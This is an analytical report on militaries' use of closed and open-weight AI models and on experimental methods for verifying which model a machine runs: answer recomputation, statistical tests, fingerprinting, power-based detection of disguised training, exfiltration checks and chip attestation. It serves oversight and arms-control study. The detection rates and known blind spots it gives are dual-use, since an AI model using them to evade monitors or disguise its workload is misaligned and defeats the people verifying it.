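The removal of Claude also gives some idea of how a safety recall might go. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can switch the model off for everyone. It cannot switch off an air-gapped copy, and Trump's June memorandum is meant to keep it that way. If the developer paused its public service, the classified copy would keep running until the government decided to stop it.

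The developer could easily warn the government about a fault by phone, without crossing the air gap. But it might not know whether the government's version had the same fault, because Claude Gov differs from the public Claude and a customer may have fine-tuned its own copy. The Pentagon would have to test the version it was running, and the prompts that triggered the fault might be classified. Unless the developer had staff cleared to see those prompts, it would have to correct the model without seeing how it had failed.

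Staff on the classified side could make the correction without bringing in new weights by restoring an earlier version, turning off a risky function or changing the standing instructions that accompany every prompt. An updated filter or a retrained model would have to go through the transfer approvals, and the Pentagon would also have to test the retrained model before using it. Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models might shorten this process.

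The operator would also have to be willing to stop. The Pentagon announced that it had ceased using Claude 220 days after Hegseth's order, even though its leaders wanted the model gone. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said in a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". A developer asking for a pause in the middle of a war would probably have less influence than Hegseth did, and commanders could argue for the kind of exemptions Davies allowed.

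Using several models, as Michael argues for, would help here. If analysts already have ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, they can switch when one develops a fault, as long as someone has tested the replacement on the same task. The developer of the faulty model would still depend on the Pentagon to tell it whether the old version was running.

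## Open-weight models in the American and Chinese militaries

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had Claude, though it could not see how the Pentagon used it. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that a military has its model, because anyone can download the file from a public website. A contractor could copy the file to a disk and take it through the usual transfer approvals to a classified network. The developer would have no contract with the user and no record of a delivery, so it would not know whom to warn about a fault. Only the military would have records of the transfer.

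Open weights come with a licence that may forbid some uses. Users accept the licence by downloading the file, and the developer has no practical way to check whether they obey it. Meta's Llama models are an example of this in both the United States and China.

### Meta's exception to its military ban

Reuters reported that Meta's terms barred the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). In November 2024 Meta made an exception for the United States, announcing that Llama was available to American agencies, including those working on defence, and to the companies that support them (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*).

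In his post, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention the ban or publish new licence wording. He wrote of "responsible and ethical uses" and international law, which leaves open whether Meta would object to, for example, a Llama model that ranks targets. Fortune (2024) interpreted the post partly as an attempt to cast Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one.

Clegg named 14 partners. Eight sell cloud services, software or data work (AWS, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir, Scale AI and Snowflake), three are defence contractors (Anduril, Leidos and Lockheed Martin), and three are consultancies (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte). He also mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming any. Meta extended the exception to Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand at about the same time, and in September 2025 to France, Germany,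 Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

Meta's exception gave the militaries on its list permission to use the model, but militaries not on the list could download the same file.

### Llama in American defence work

On November 4, Lockheed Martin (2024) described one of the first uses. It had added Llama to LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own premises. More than 40,000 of its American employees were already using the tool, but Llama was a recent addition, and the figure does not show how many of them had used it. The work was Lockheed's own, such as writing code and analysing data, and the company did not mention a classified network.

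According to Clegg, Oracle was building a tool on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could find faults faster and return aircraft to service sooner. Maintenance manuals for military aircraft are often controlled but unclassified, so a tool like Oracle's might not need a Secret network.

Scale AI, in which Meta was an investor, was doing work closer to combat, fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". It offered the resulting model, Defense Llama, only in controlled government environments, a description that fits both classified and unclassified systems.

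The evidence on classified networks is indirect. Clegg wrote that AWS and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for "sensitive data", but "sensitive" is not a classification level and could mean IL4 as easily as IL6. He also wrote that IBM was bringing Llama to data centres run by national security agencies. This is more suggestive, because such agencies do much of their work on classified systems, but they also have unclassified ones.

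An analyst with the right permissions could also run Llama through Azure Machine Learning on Microsoft's top-secret cloud without Meta knowing. Llama has probably run on some American classified network, given how many contractors were working with it, but these announcements show only that doing so would have been easy.

### ChatBIT

Three days before Lockheed's announcement, Pomfret and Pang reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a model called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama. Meta told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its policy. But because the weights were public, Meta had few ways to enforce it.

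*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) appeared in a Chinese defence technology journal. Two of its six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body, and four at civilian universities. The six argued that existing language models invent too many facts for intelligence work. To reduce the problem, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a Llama model on them.

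The model had 13 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek's V3. Reuters identified it as Llama 2, but also dated its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the original LLaMA. The paper's abstract calls it LLaMA-13B, so the original is more likely. Meta had offered those weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online in March 2023. The Chinese team could have obtained a copy without asking Meta.

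Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, which is also a fine-tuned LLaMA. They used standard measures of how closely a model's answer matches the wording of a reference answer.

| Measure | What it compares | ChatBIT's lead |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 1.59 |

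These leads are small if the scores are out of 100, as they usually are. The scores also measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a false answer that reuses most of the reference's words can score well. The test shows little more than that, as expected, a model trained on military dialogues matches military reference answers better than a general chatbot does.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a more informative example from the ChatBIT paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory while Vicuna got it wrong. But the researchers chose the example themselves. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded that ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model", which is too generous given that it beat only one model of the same size.

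The Chinese researchers needed only enough data to adjust LLaMA, which Meta had already trained on about a trillion fragments of text. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of fragments used to train most models, but her comparison does not account for this advantage of starting from open weights.

Other Chinese teams used Llama 2 in simulations. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the quick adjustments. According to Cheung, this raised the simulated reward, the score the program learns from, by about 25 to 31 percent. A team at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to command simulated troops. Like the ChatBIT paper, these studies are good evidence that defence researchers had the weights and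 could train or run them. Pomfret and Pang found no statement in the ChatBIT paper that the model had entered service.

### DeepSeek in Chinese procurement records

In 2025 Chinese military buyers turned to domestic open-weight models, above all DeepSeek's. The evidence comes mainly from tenders, public notices in which military units describe what they want to buy. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence-industry procurement records by late May. The earliest dated from February, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model. References to Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's ChatGLM, two other Chinese model families, were much rarer.

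Other counts were lower. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of separate PLA documents over about six months. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organizations that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). The three counts are compatible, because Haver's includes repeated references to the same document and covers the defence industry as well as the PLA. Reuters also reported, in The Jerusalem Post, that it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had found.

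*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives several examples of what PLA units requested in these notices, drawn from their study of thousands of PLA documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, question answering, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

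In March 2025, a Chinese military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The same two phrases appear in a July 10 notice cited in a congressional report, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The military may have advertised one project twice, in which case counting tenders would overstate demand.

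The model name in a tender can also hide a model's American origin. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek made its best-known model of that size by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted to run a version of Llama that a search of the records for "Llama" would miss.

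### From a tender to a running model

A tender shows that a military office wanted something and had approval to advertise for it. Someone then has to win the contract, deliver the system, install it and get people to use it, and there is usually less public information about each step. CSET, summarizing its research, calls the PLA's tenders a "wish list" and recommends continued monitoring for early signs of operational deployment.

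McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, but they also write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". The first statement fits their evidence better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, examined later records and, according to IANS, found no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

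Some documents show more than a tender does. Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of them, 100 Trust, sells servers with Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work. The Chinese software company TRS wrote in its annual report that "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities were customers for its intelligence model, which belongs to a family built on DeepSeek. Haver cites this as evidence that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Falsely listing military customers would be risky for TRS, though, so its sales claims are probably more reliable than any claims about how well the model works.

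The best evidence of a model on a closed military network comes from a research paper. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries a Reuters investigation, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries, a method called distillation, so that the model could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. The paper describes a design for classified use in more detail than any tender, but the people who built the system wrote it, and the PLA did not reply to Reuters.

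Patent applications are weaker evidence. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, filed one in December 2024, six weeks after the Reuters story, that again proposed using Llama, among other models, to write intelligence briefs. That suggests Meta's objection had little effect. But another PLA application lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that Google DeepMind never released. The applicants could not have run them, so a model's name in a patent application may mean only that the applicants had read about it.

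Chinese military researchers also publish technical claims that are hard to believe. Cheung and Lau cite one paper's claim that DeepSeek is an eighth of the size of GPT-4 and could run on a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's full models need a large server. Another paper describes V3 as more compact than R1, although both have the same number of weights. Both papers may refer to the smaller distilled versions, but an inspector who relied on them would not know which file to look for.

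The record may also understate the PLA's use of open-weight models. A unit does not need a tender to download DeepSeek, and the most secret projects are the least likely to appear on a public website. Reuters, quoted by OODA Loop, noted that the extent of deployment is a state secret. Cheung and Lau called adoption "nascent" in October 2025 and reported doubts inside the PLA about unstable answers and "over-aggressive target assignments". By January 2026 the PLA was seeking servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, according to IANS. DeepSeek very likely runs on some Chinese military networks, but the documents do not show how many or whether commanders rely on it.

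### Nemotron, Reflection and an ageing Llama

Two of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement, Nvidia and Reflection, were to supply open models. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open models designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection is an American start-up that began with coding agents and turned to open-weight models in 2025.

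Unlike with an anonymous download, the Pentagon has a supplier under these agreements, and some official there knows which model the supplier provided. The contract probably buys help with installation, fine-tuning and updates, since the Pentagon could have downloaded the weights for free. If the relationship failed as Anthropic's did, the Pentagon could in principle keep running the model and find another contractor to maintain it. The War Department wrote in its May release that it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", and open weights serve that purpose better than a second closed supplier.

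Llama's military users face a different problem, because Meta turned to closed models in 2026. The copies already on government servers still work, and contractors can keep fine-tuning them, but users cannot count on Meta to release a better Llama or correct faults in the old one. A user who wants a stronger model will have to move to another open family, such as Nemotron, or buy access to a closed model and accept its supplier's terms. Systems that depend on heavily fine-tuned versions may stay on Llama for years, because each replacement needs new testing and approval.

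### The dispute over openness

Clegg argued that an open standard for AI would emerge with or without American involvement, and that the United States and its allies would be better off if it were American. For a military, the more immediate advantage of open weights is control. Nobody outside can withdraw the model or replace it without notice, and the operator can train away refusals without asking a developer to accept a phrase such as "minimal refusal rates". The operator can also test the exact file it will use as many times as it likes.

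A user who has a model's weights still cannot predict everything the model will do. The House committees found that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Some Chinese analysts similarly fear that open-source systems, including DeepSeek, could expose code, leak data or be manipulated by an adversary. They proposed tracing models with watermarks, hidden marks that identify where a model or its output came from.

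Because the developer of an open-weight model has published the file, an outside inspector could compute its hash without the developer's cooperation, or compare a suspect system's answers with those of a public copy. This advantage ends when a military fine-tunes the model. China's Ordnance Science and Research Academy, part of NORINCO, obtained a patent in May 2025 on a ChatGLM model trained with spies' reports and intercepted signals. If anyone built it, its weights would probably be secret even though ChatGLM is public.

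Critics of open release stress that it cannot be undone. A developer that discovered its open model helped people to build weapons could take down its own copy and publish a warning, but it could not recall the others. Cheung called licence restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made the same point about Llama's ban. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the ChatBIT story by backing the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights, according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024).

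Such a law would not have affected the Llama weights already in China. The case that it would have denied the PLA much is weaker because Chinese units were asking for DeepSeek within months of the ChatBIT story. Unit 96941's use of GPT-3.5 shows that others can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities from its answers, although the model's developer can watch for suspicious accounts. The stronger argument for restriction is that if an American developer released the weights of a future model far ahead of any made in China, the PLA could have them the same day.

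Counting copies is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to verify a limit. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) put downloads of the Qwen family at more than 700 million and described the supply chain for AI software as "incredibly difficult to audit". Even an exact download figure would not give the number of copies, because one computer may download the same file a hundred times and one download can supply every machine on an air-gapped network. The House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was "hard to track", even though Congress can demand documents and most of the computers in the American economy are connected to the internet.

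## Experiments on checking which model is running

Nobody can count the copies of a model that anyone can download, so an inspector would probably have to start with the machines a government declares. Since 2024 researchers have tested ways to check whether a machine is running the declared model, whether someone has changed that model, and whether the machine is also being used for training. Some of this work is meant to help customers check that a commercial AI service gives them the model they pay for, and some is meant for future treaties on AI. The experiments used commercial services, rented chips and mostly open-weight models. None took place on a classified network, so what follows about classified systems is inference.

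### What a hash can settle

When a file crosses the air gap, staff compare hashes made by a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with that hash or to reconstruct a file from its hash. A developer could therefore give an inspector the hash of a secret model without revealing the weights, and the inspector could later use it to recognize the file.

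Any change to a file changes its hash, so an operator who stores the weights at lower precision to fit them on fewer chips gets a new hash even though the model behaves almost the same. A matching hash shows only that the file is on the disk. The chips may be computing with another file, and the inspector has to trust the program that calculated the hash on the operator's machine.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

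A checker who has the declared weights can repeat some of the machine's work and compare the results. But two runs of the same model often differ. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is handling. In one test, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with random sampling turned off.

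Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method that tolerates this noise. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and usually choose each one partly at random. The random choices come from a seed, a starting number that makes them repeatable. The check works like this:

1. The provider answers a prompt and gives the checker the prompt, the answer, the seed and the settings.
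2. The checker feeds the prompt and the answer together into a trusted copy of the model. This takes less computing than writing the answer again.
3. At each position, the trusted copy gives every possible next token a score, *l*. The checker adds the random noise *g* that the seed dictates, multiplied by the temperature *T*, a setting for how random the answers are. The token with the highest total, *l* + *T* × *g*, is the one the provider should have chosen.
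4. The checker subtracts the total of the provider's actual token from the highest total. The gap is zero when the tokens match.
5. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than honest machines produce.

The researchers tried this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They ran each model in nine configurations and collected about a million tokens from each. Five configurations used different chips or software but had no deliberate fault, and the other four had one. More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and checker.

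The researchers measured how well the method separated faulty batches from honest ones while keeping false alarms to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens for severe quantization, which here meant storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Subtler faults took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the two smallest faults stayed hard to detect unless the checker used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. The researchers left one honest configuration out of their main results for that model because its ordinary noise was about as large as the effect of a real fault. An inspector at an unfamiliar military installation would have the same problem telling ordinary noise from a fault.

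*LLM-42* (2026) reports that some serving software now has modes that remove much of the variation between runs. If an operator used one of these modes and the checker had identical hardware, their runs should match exactly and the checker would not need a statistical test.

The *DiFR* experiments did not test fine-tuning, the change that matters most on a military network. Heavy fine-tuning should alter more tokens than rounding does, and so should be easier to detect, but a light adjustment that affects only a few kinds of request might leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks that let a customer confirm that a provider carried out fine-tuning. An inspector would more often want to confirm that nobody had fine-tuned the model, which is harder to prove.

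*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check, run on a separate, isolated server, meant to stop an intruder from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the hidden information that could pass unnoticed to under 0.5%, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%.

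In principle, a checker could verify which model is running without seeing its weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. This would suit a classified system, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a proof system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

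The operator of a classified system has the prompts and answers needed for recomputation if it keeps logs, but it may not record the seeds, and it would not give analysts' questions to a foreign inspector. One arrangement that might avoid this, although nobody has tested it, is to keep the checking server inside the classified network, where it would recompute real traffic and report only whether the batch passed. The inspector would need to examine that server beforehand and be sure that nobody had replaced it since.

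In the second arrangement, the inspector brings harmless prompts, the operator runs them with randomness turned off, and an official reviews the answers before they leave. Karvonen and colleagues used such prompts to check outside companies that serve an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and they needed no random seeds. The review would be manageable, since 300 tokens is about half a page and 5,000 is perhaps ten pages. But the result would apply only to the test prompts, and the machine might run a different model for analysts.

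Both arrangements need reference weights, which are public only for an unmodified open model. For Claude Gov, the inspector would have to ask Anthropic to run the comparison and trust the result it reported.

### Recognizing a model from its answers

Statistical tests need less cooperation because they use only the text that a model returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Llama were serving the model Meta had released. Their test has four steps:

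1. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference copy.
2. The tester compares the answers position by position and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same place.
3. The tester works out the average similarity among the service's answers, adds the average among the reference answers, and subtracts twice the average between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
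4. The tester repeats the calculation on pairs of samples from the reference copy to see how large the result gets by chance, and sets the threshold so that an honest service fails 5% of the time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, 77.4% of the time. It told nearly all pairs of entirely different models apart every time, but managed this only about 75% of the time for some close relatives in the Llama family. Of 31 commercial Llama services tested, 11 did not match Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

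Their result on fine-tuning is the most relevant to a military network. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 examples, and after 42 small updates the test detected the change more than half the time. This worked even when the model had trained on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If the same holds for military data, an inspector might be able to use prompts about ordinary subjects to detect that someone had fine-tuned a model on secret documents. Nobody has tried this with a frontier model or with classified training data.

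A single reference is a weak basis for accusing an operator, because honest operators run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for these differences. The tester scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then finds the one temperature that best explains the whole batch. The tester then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising and compares that number with a threshold drawn from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

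On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The company then simulated services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting, with a median of 99%. It did poorly when the substitute was an older version of the same model, and in one combination it never detected the substitution. When the company required two older methods, including that of Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected anything in the main comparison. The company was testing its own product against adapted versions of its rivals' methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the comparison shows that a figure like 77.4% depends heavily on knowing how an honest operator would run the model.

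Recomputation and *API-TAIL* both require the weights of the claimed model, but the method in *Forty Questions* (2026) does not. It builds on a survey that asked 105 models for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color". Models often give the same answers, but each has a few unusual ones that it repeats. A tester records these once for each known model and then looks for them in the answers of an unknown one. Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four was a substitute, one was probably the right model in a different reasoning mode, and two were unexplained. The false-alarm rate is therefore between one and three in 95, depending on whether the two unexplained services ran the models they claimed.

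Identifying a modified model is harder than picking one from a list. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight questions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran the LLMmap software on 22 suspect models to find each one's parent. The software ranked the right parent first in only five cases and among the top three in 11. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), earlier work had found that such fingerprinting misses quantized versions of the same model. An inspector could not rely on such a tool to show that, for example, a PLA system descended from Llama.

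Detecting that a model has changed since the last visit is easier than identifying it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that a service assigns to the first token of an answer on different dates. This method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the service reveals its probabilities, which a military could arrange on its own server. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect changes from the text alone. But the changes it lists include new standing instructions, and an inspector would need to know whether the weights had changed or only the instructions. A test this sensitive could also raise an alarm after every routine update.

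Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used fingerprinting and the test of Gao and colleagues to examine unofficial resellers, and warned that passing does not certify that a service is faithful. The result covers only the prompts the tester used.

On a classified network, the inspector would need a reference to compare answers with and someone to type prompts into a working terminal. The amount of text that has to leave the network depends on the test. A few dozen one-word answers would fit on one sheet of paper. The Llama test would produce about 12,500 tokens, or perhaps 25 pages, and *API-TAIL* with long answers would produce up to 80,000 tokens, about as much as a novel. The official reviewing the answers would have to consider whether a model with access to secret files had repeated anything from them. The operator could disconnect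 the files for the test, but the inspector would then be examining a different setup from the one analysts use.

A platform like Maven adds another complication because it runs several models at once. If Maven had openly sent a question to ChatGPT, an answer that did not come from Claude would not be a sign of cheating. The operator would have to declare which model handles which task, or give the inspector direct access to each model.

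### Telling training from inference

A rule might allow a government to run a model but not to train or fine-tune it on the same machines. To check compliance, an inspector can measure how the chips behave instead of reading what they process. Running a model only requires calculating forward through its layers. Training also requires working backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and these extra steps change how much power the chip draws and how it uses its memory.

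In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and about 30% of the runs were training that they had deliberately disguised. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of training and raising false alarms on 3.06% of other work. If that false alarm rate applied to every 30 seconds of data, a chip running no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day, so a real monitor would have to wait for several suspicious results in a row.

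The classifier was also tested on disguises it had not seen before. It still detected at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips in one server, which is how anyone would train a large model. The detection rate fell to 43% in the hardest case, a disguise designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

The readings come from software that the operator controls, so they are useful against an uncooperative operator only if the chip protects them. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: readings that the operator cannot alter, a signature on each report, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. The chips in their experiments did not have all of these protections.

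In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered training, including fine-tuning, and inference for 17 open-weight models, as well as 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier put 97% of the recordings into the right category, even for models it had not encountered. In another 680 recordings, they disguised the training in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three disguises it had not seen, and 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule written for the fourth disguise raised that to at least 98%, but the higher figure is little evidence of how well the method would catch a disguise nobody has thought of.

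A classifier trained in one laboratory may also fail in another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version labelled all ordinary prompt processing as training, and the other completely missed one kind of hidden training.

In Kimpson's own method, the inspector records the power signature of the work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the chip's signature looks different. This requires no examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours on one H200 running a very small model of 168 million weights, with periods of training hidden among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 hidden periods in the test, usually about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

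The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and answered prompts for less than half an hour. Kimpson calculated that, with so little data, the true false-alarm rate for that work could be as high as six an hour. The declared work was also very simple compared with that of a military platform serving several models to thousands of people. An alarm does not show that training took place either, because the monitor reacts the same way to any undeclared computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts questions but does not prove a violation.

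The method depends on a good recording of the declared work. If the recording omits idle time, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when the chip is idle, so the inspector can see that something is wrong. With other errors in the recording, the monitor raised no alarms and missed every period of hidden training. With recordings from only one session, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with work known to be prohibited.

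These conditions would be hard to meet on a classified network. An inspector would have to stand next to the server while the operator ran its normal work, although the operator could use harmless prompts for the recording. The inspector might also need new recordings for each new model, and Hegseth's 30-day target would make this more frequent. Nobody has tested how much a new model or harmless prompts would change the signature.

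The probe may worry the host more than the visits. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and weights, and others that recovered users' text from a model's internal activity. A security officer would have good reason to stop a foreign government from attaching such a device to a top-secret server. The host might accept a sealed device that kept the recording and released only a yes-or-no answer. A probe that measured less often would probably also leak less, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one in 256 measurements.

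An inspector could measure a whole building's power use without entering the server room. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies this approach with an external meter, but only in simulated data. The method would suit a large cloud region better than one server in a locked room, whose power use would be hard to distinguish from that of the lights and air conditioning. It might detect a large training run, but a short fine-tuning job on one server would be a small part of the total.

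*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may grow more alike as the two kinds of computing converge, which would make the distinction less useful. Even a classifier that separated them perfectly would not identify the model or what people were asking it to do.

### Signed statements from the chip

Hardware attestation addresses the main weakness of a hash, which is that the inspector has to trust the machine that calculates it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter, even if the operator controls the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes remote attestation as proof that a program is running as expected on a machine that the checker cannot inspect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable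 without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the proof works. In outline:

1. As the protected area starts, the processor hashes the code and data it loads and links the hashes into a chain.
2. The processor puts the result in a report and signs it with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The checker verifies the signature, makes sure that the report is new, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

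If everything matches, the checker has good evidence that the machine started with the approved software. To cover the model too, the software must include the weights in what it hashes and must not load other weights afterwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that a chip could certify the exact program and model that produced an answer, or return a hash of the inputs and outputs. The second option might suit classified work, because the operator could later show that a log was complete without having published its contents.

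These papers give no detection or false-alarm rates that an inspector could compare with those of the other methods. Forging a report would require stealing a key or breaking the chip's protection, and laboratory trials cannot measure how likely a state is to do that. The open question is whether the method works on large models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that ran safety tests on a Llama model inside a protected area. It was slow and costly because it used ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and it could handle only a quantized version of the model. The paper estimates that a version on suitable AI chips might still take about five times the normal computation. Models too large for one chip would need extra preparation.

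A frontier model runs on several chips at once, and a cloud region may contain thousands. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that a trusted report from one chip may not give auditors enough information about such a deployment. Even valid reports from every declared server would tell an inspector nothing about undeclared servers.

In principle, attestation requires less access to a classified system than the other methods. The inspector needs the approved hashes and the signed reports, but not the weights, the prompts or physical access to the machine. Attestation could also show that a safety classifier was loaded next to the model, which would be direct evidence about OpenAI's safety stack. But the reports would still need to pass through the transfer approvals, and they might disclose how many machines the government has. The checker also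 needs the manufacturer's current certificates, including a list of keys that are no longer safe, and on an air-gapped network someone would have to carry these in by hand. Nobody has reported testing this kind of inspection.

Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. American companies design the leading AI chips, and a Chinese inspector might suspect that one of them would sign a false report for its government. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei, whose chips PLA contractors sell. The *Attestable Audits* prototype could run the same steps on several kinds of hardware, so that each party could choose which signature to believe. But secrets would then be only as safe as the least secure of those chips.

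### Access, performance and the air gap

| Method | What the checker needs | Measured performance | What an air gap removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Reference hash; a trusted program on the machine | Practically exact for an unchanged file | Remote reading of the file |
| Recomputing answers (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, prompts, answers, settings and usually seeds | Near-perfect detection of severe quantization in 300 tokens at 1% false alarms | Free access to answers; real prompts are secret |
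| Comparing many answers (Gao and colleagues) | A reference copy and about 250 answers | 77.4% typical detection at 5% false alarms | Unlimited questions; an official reviews each answer |
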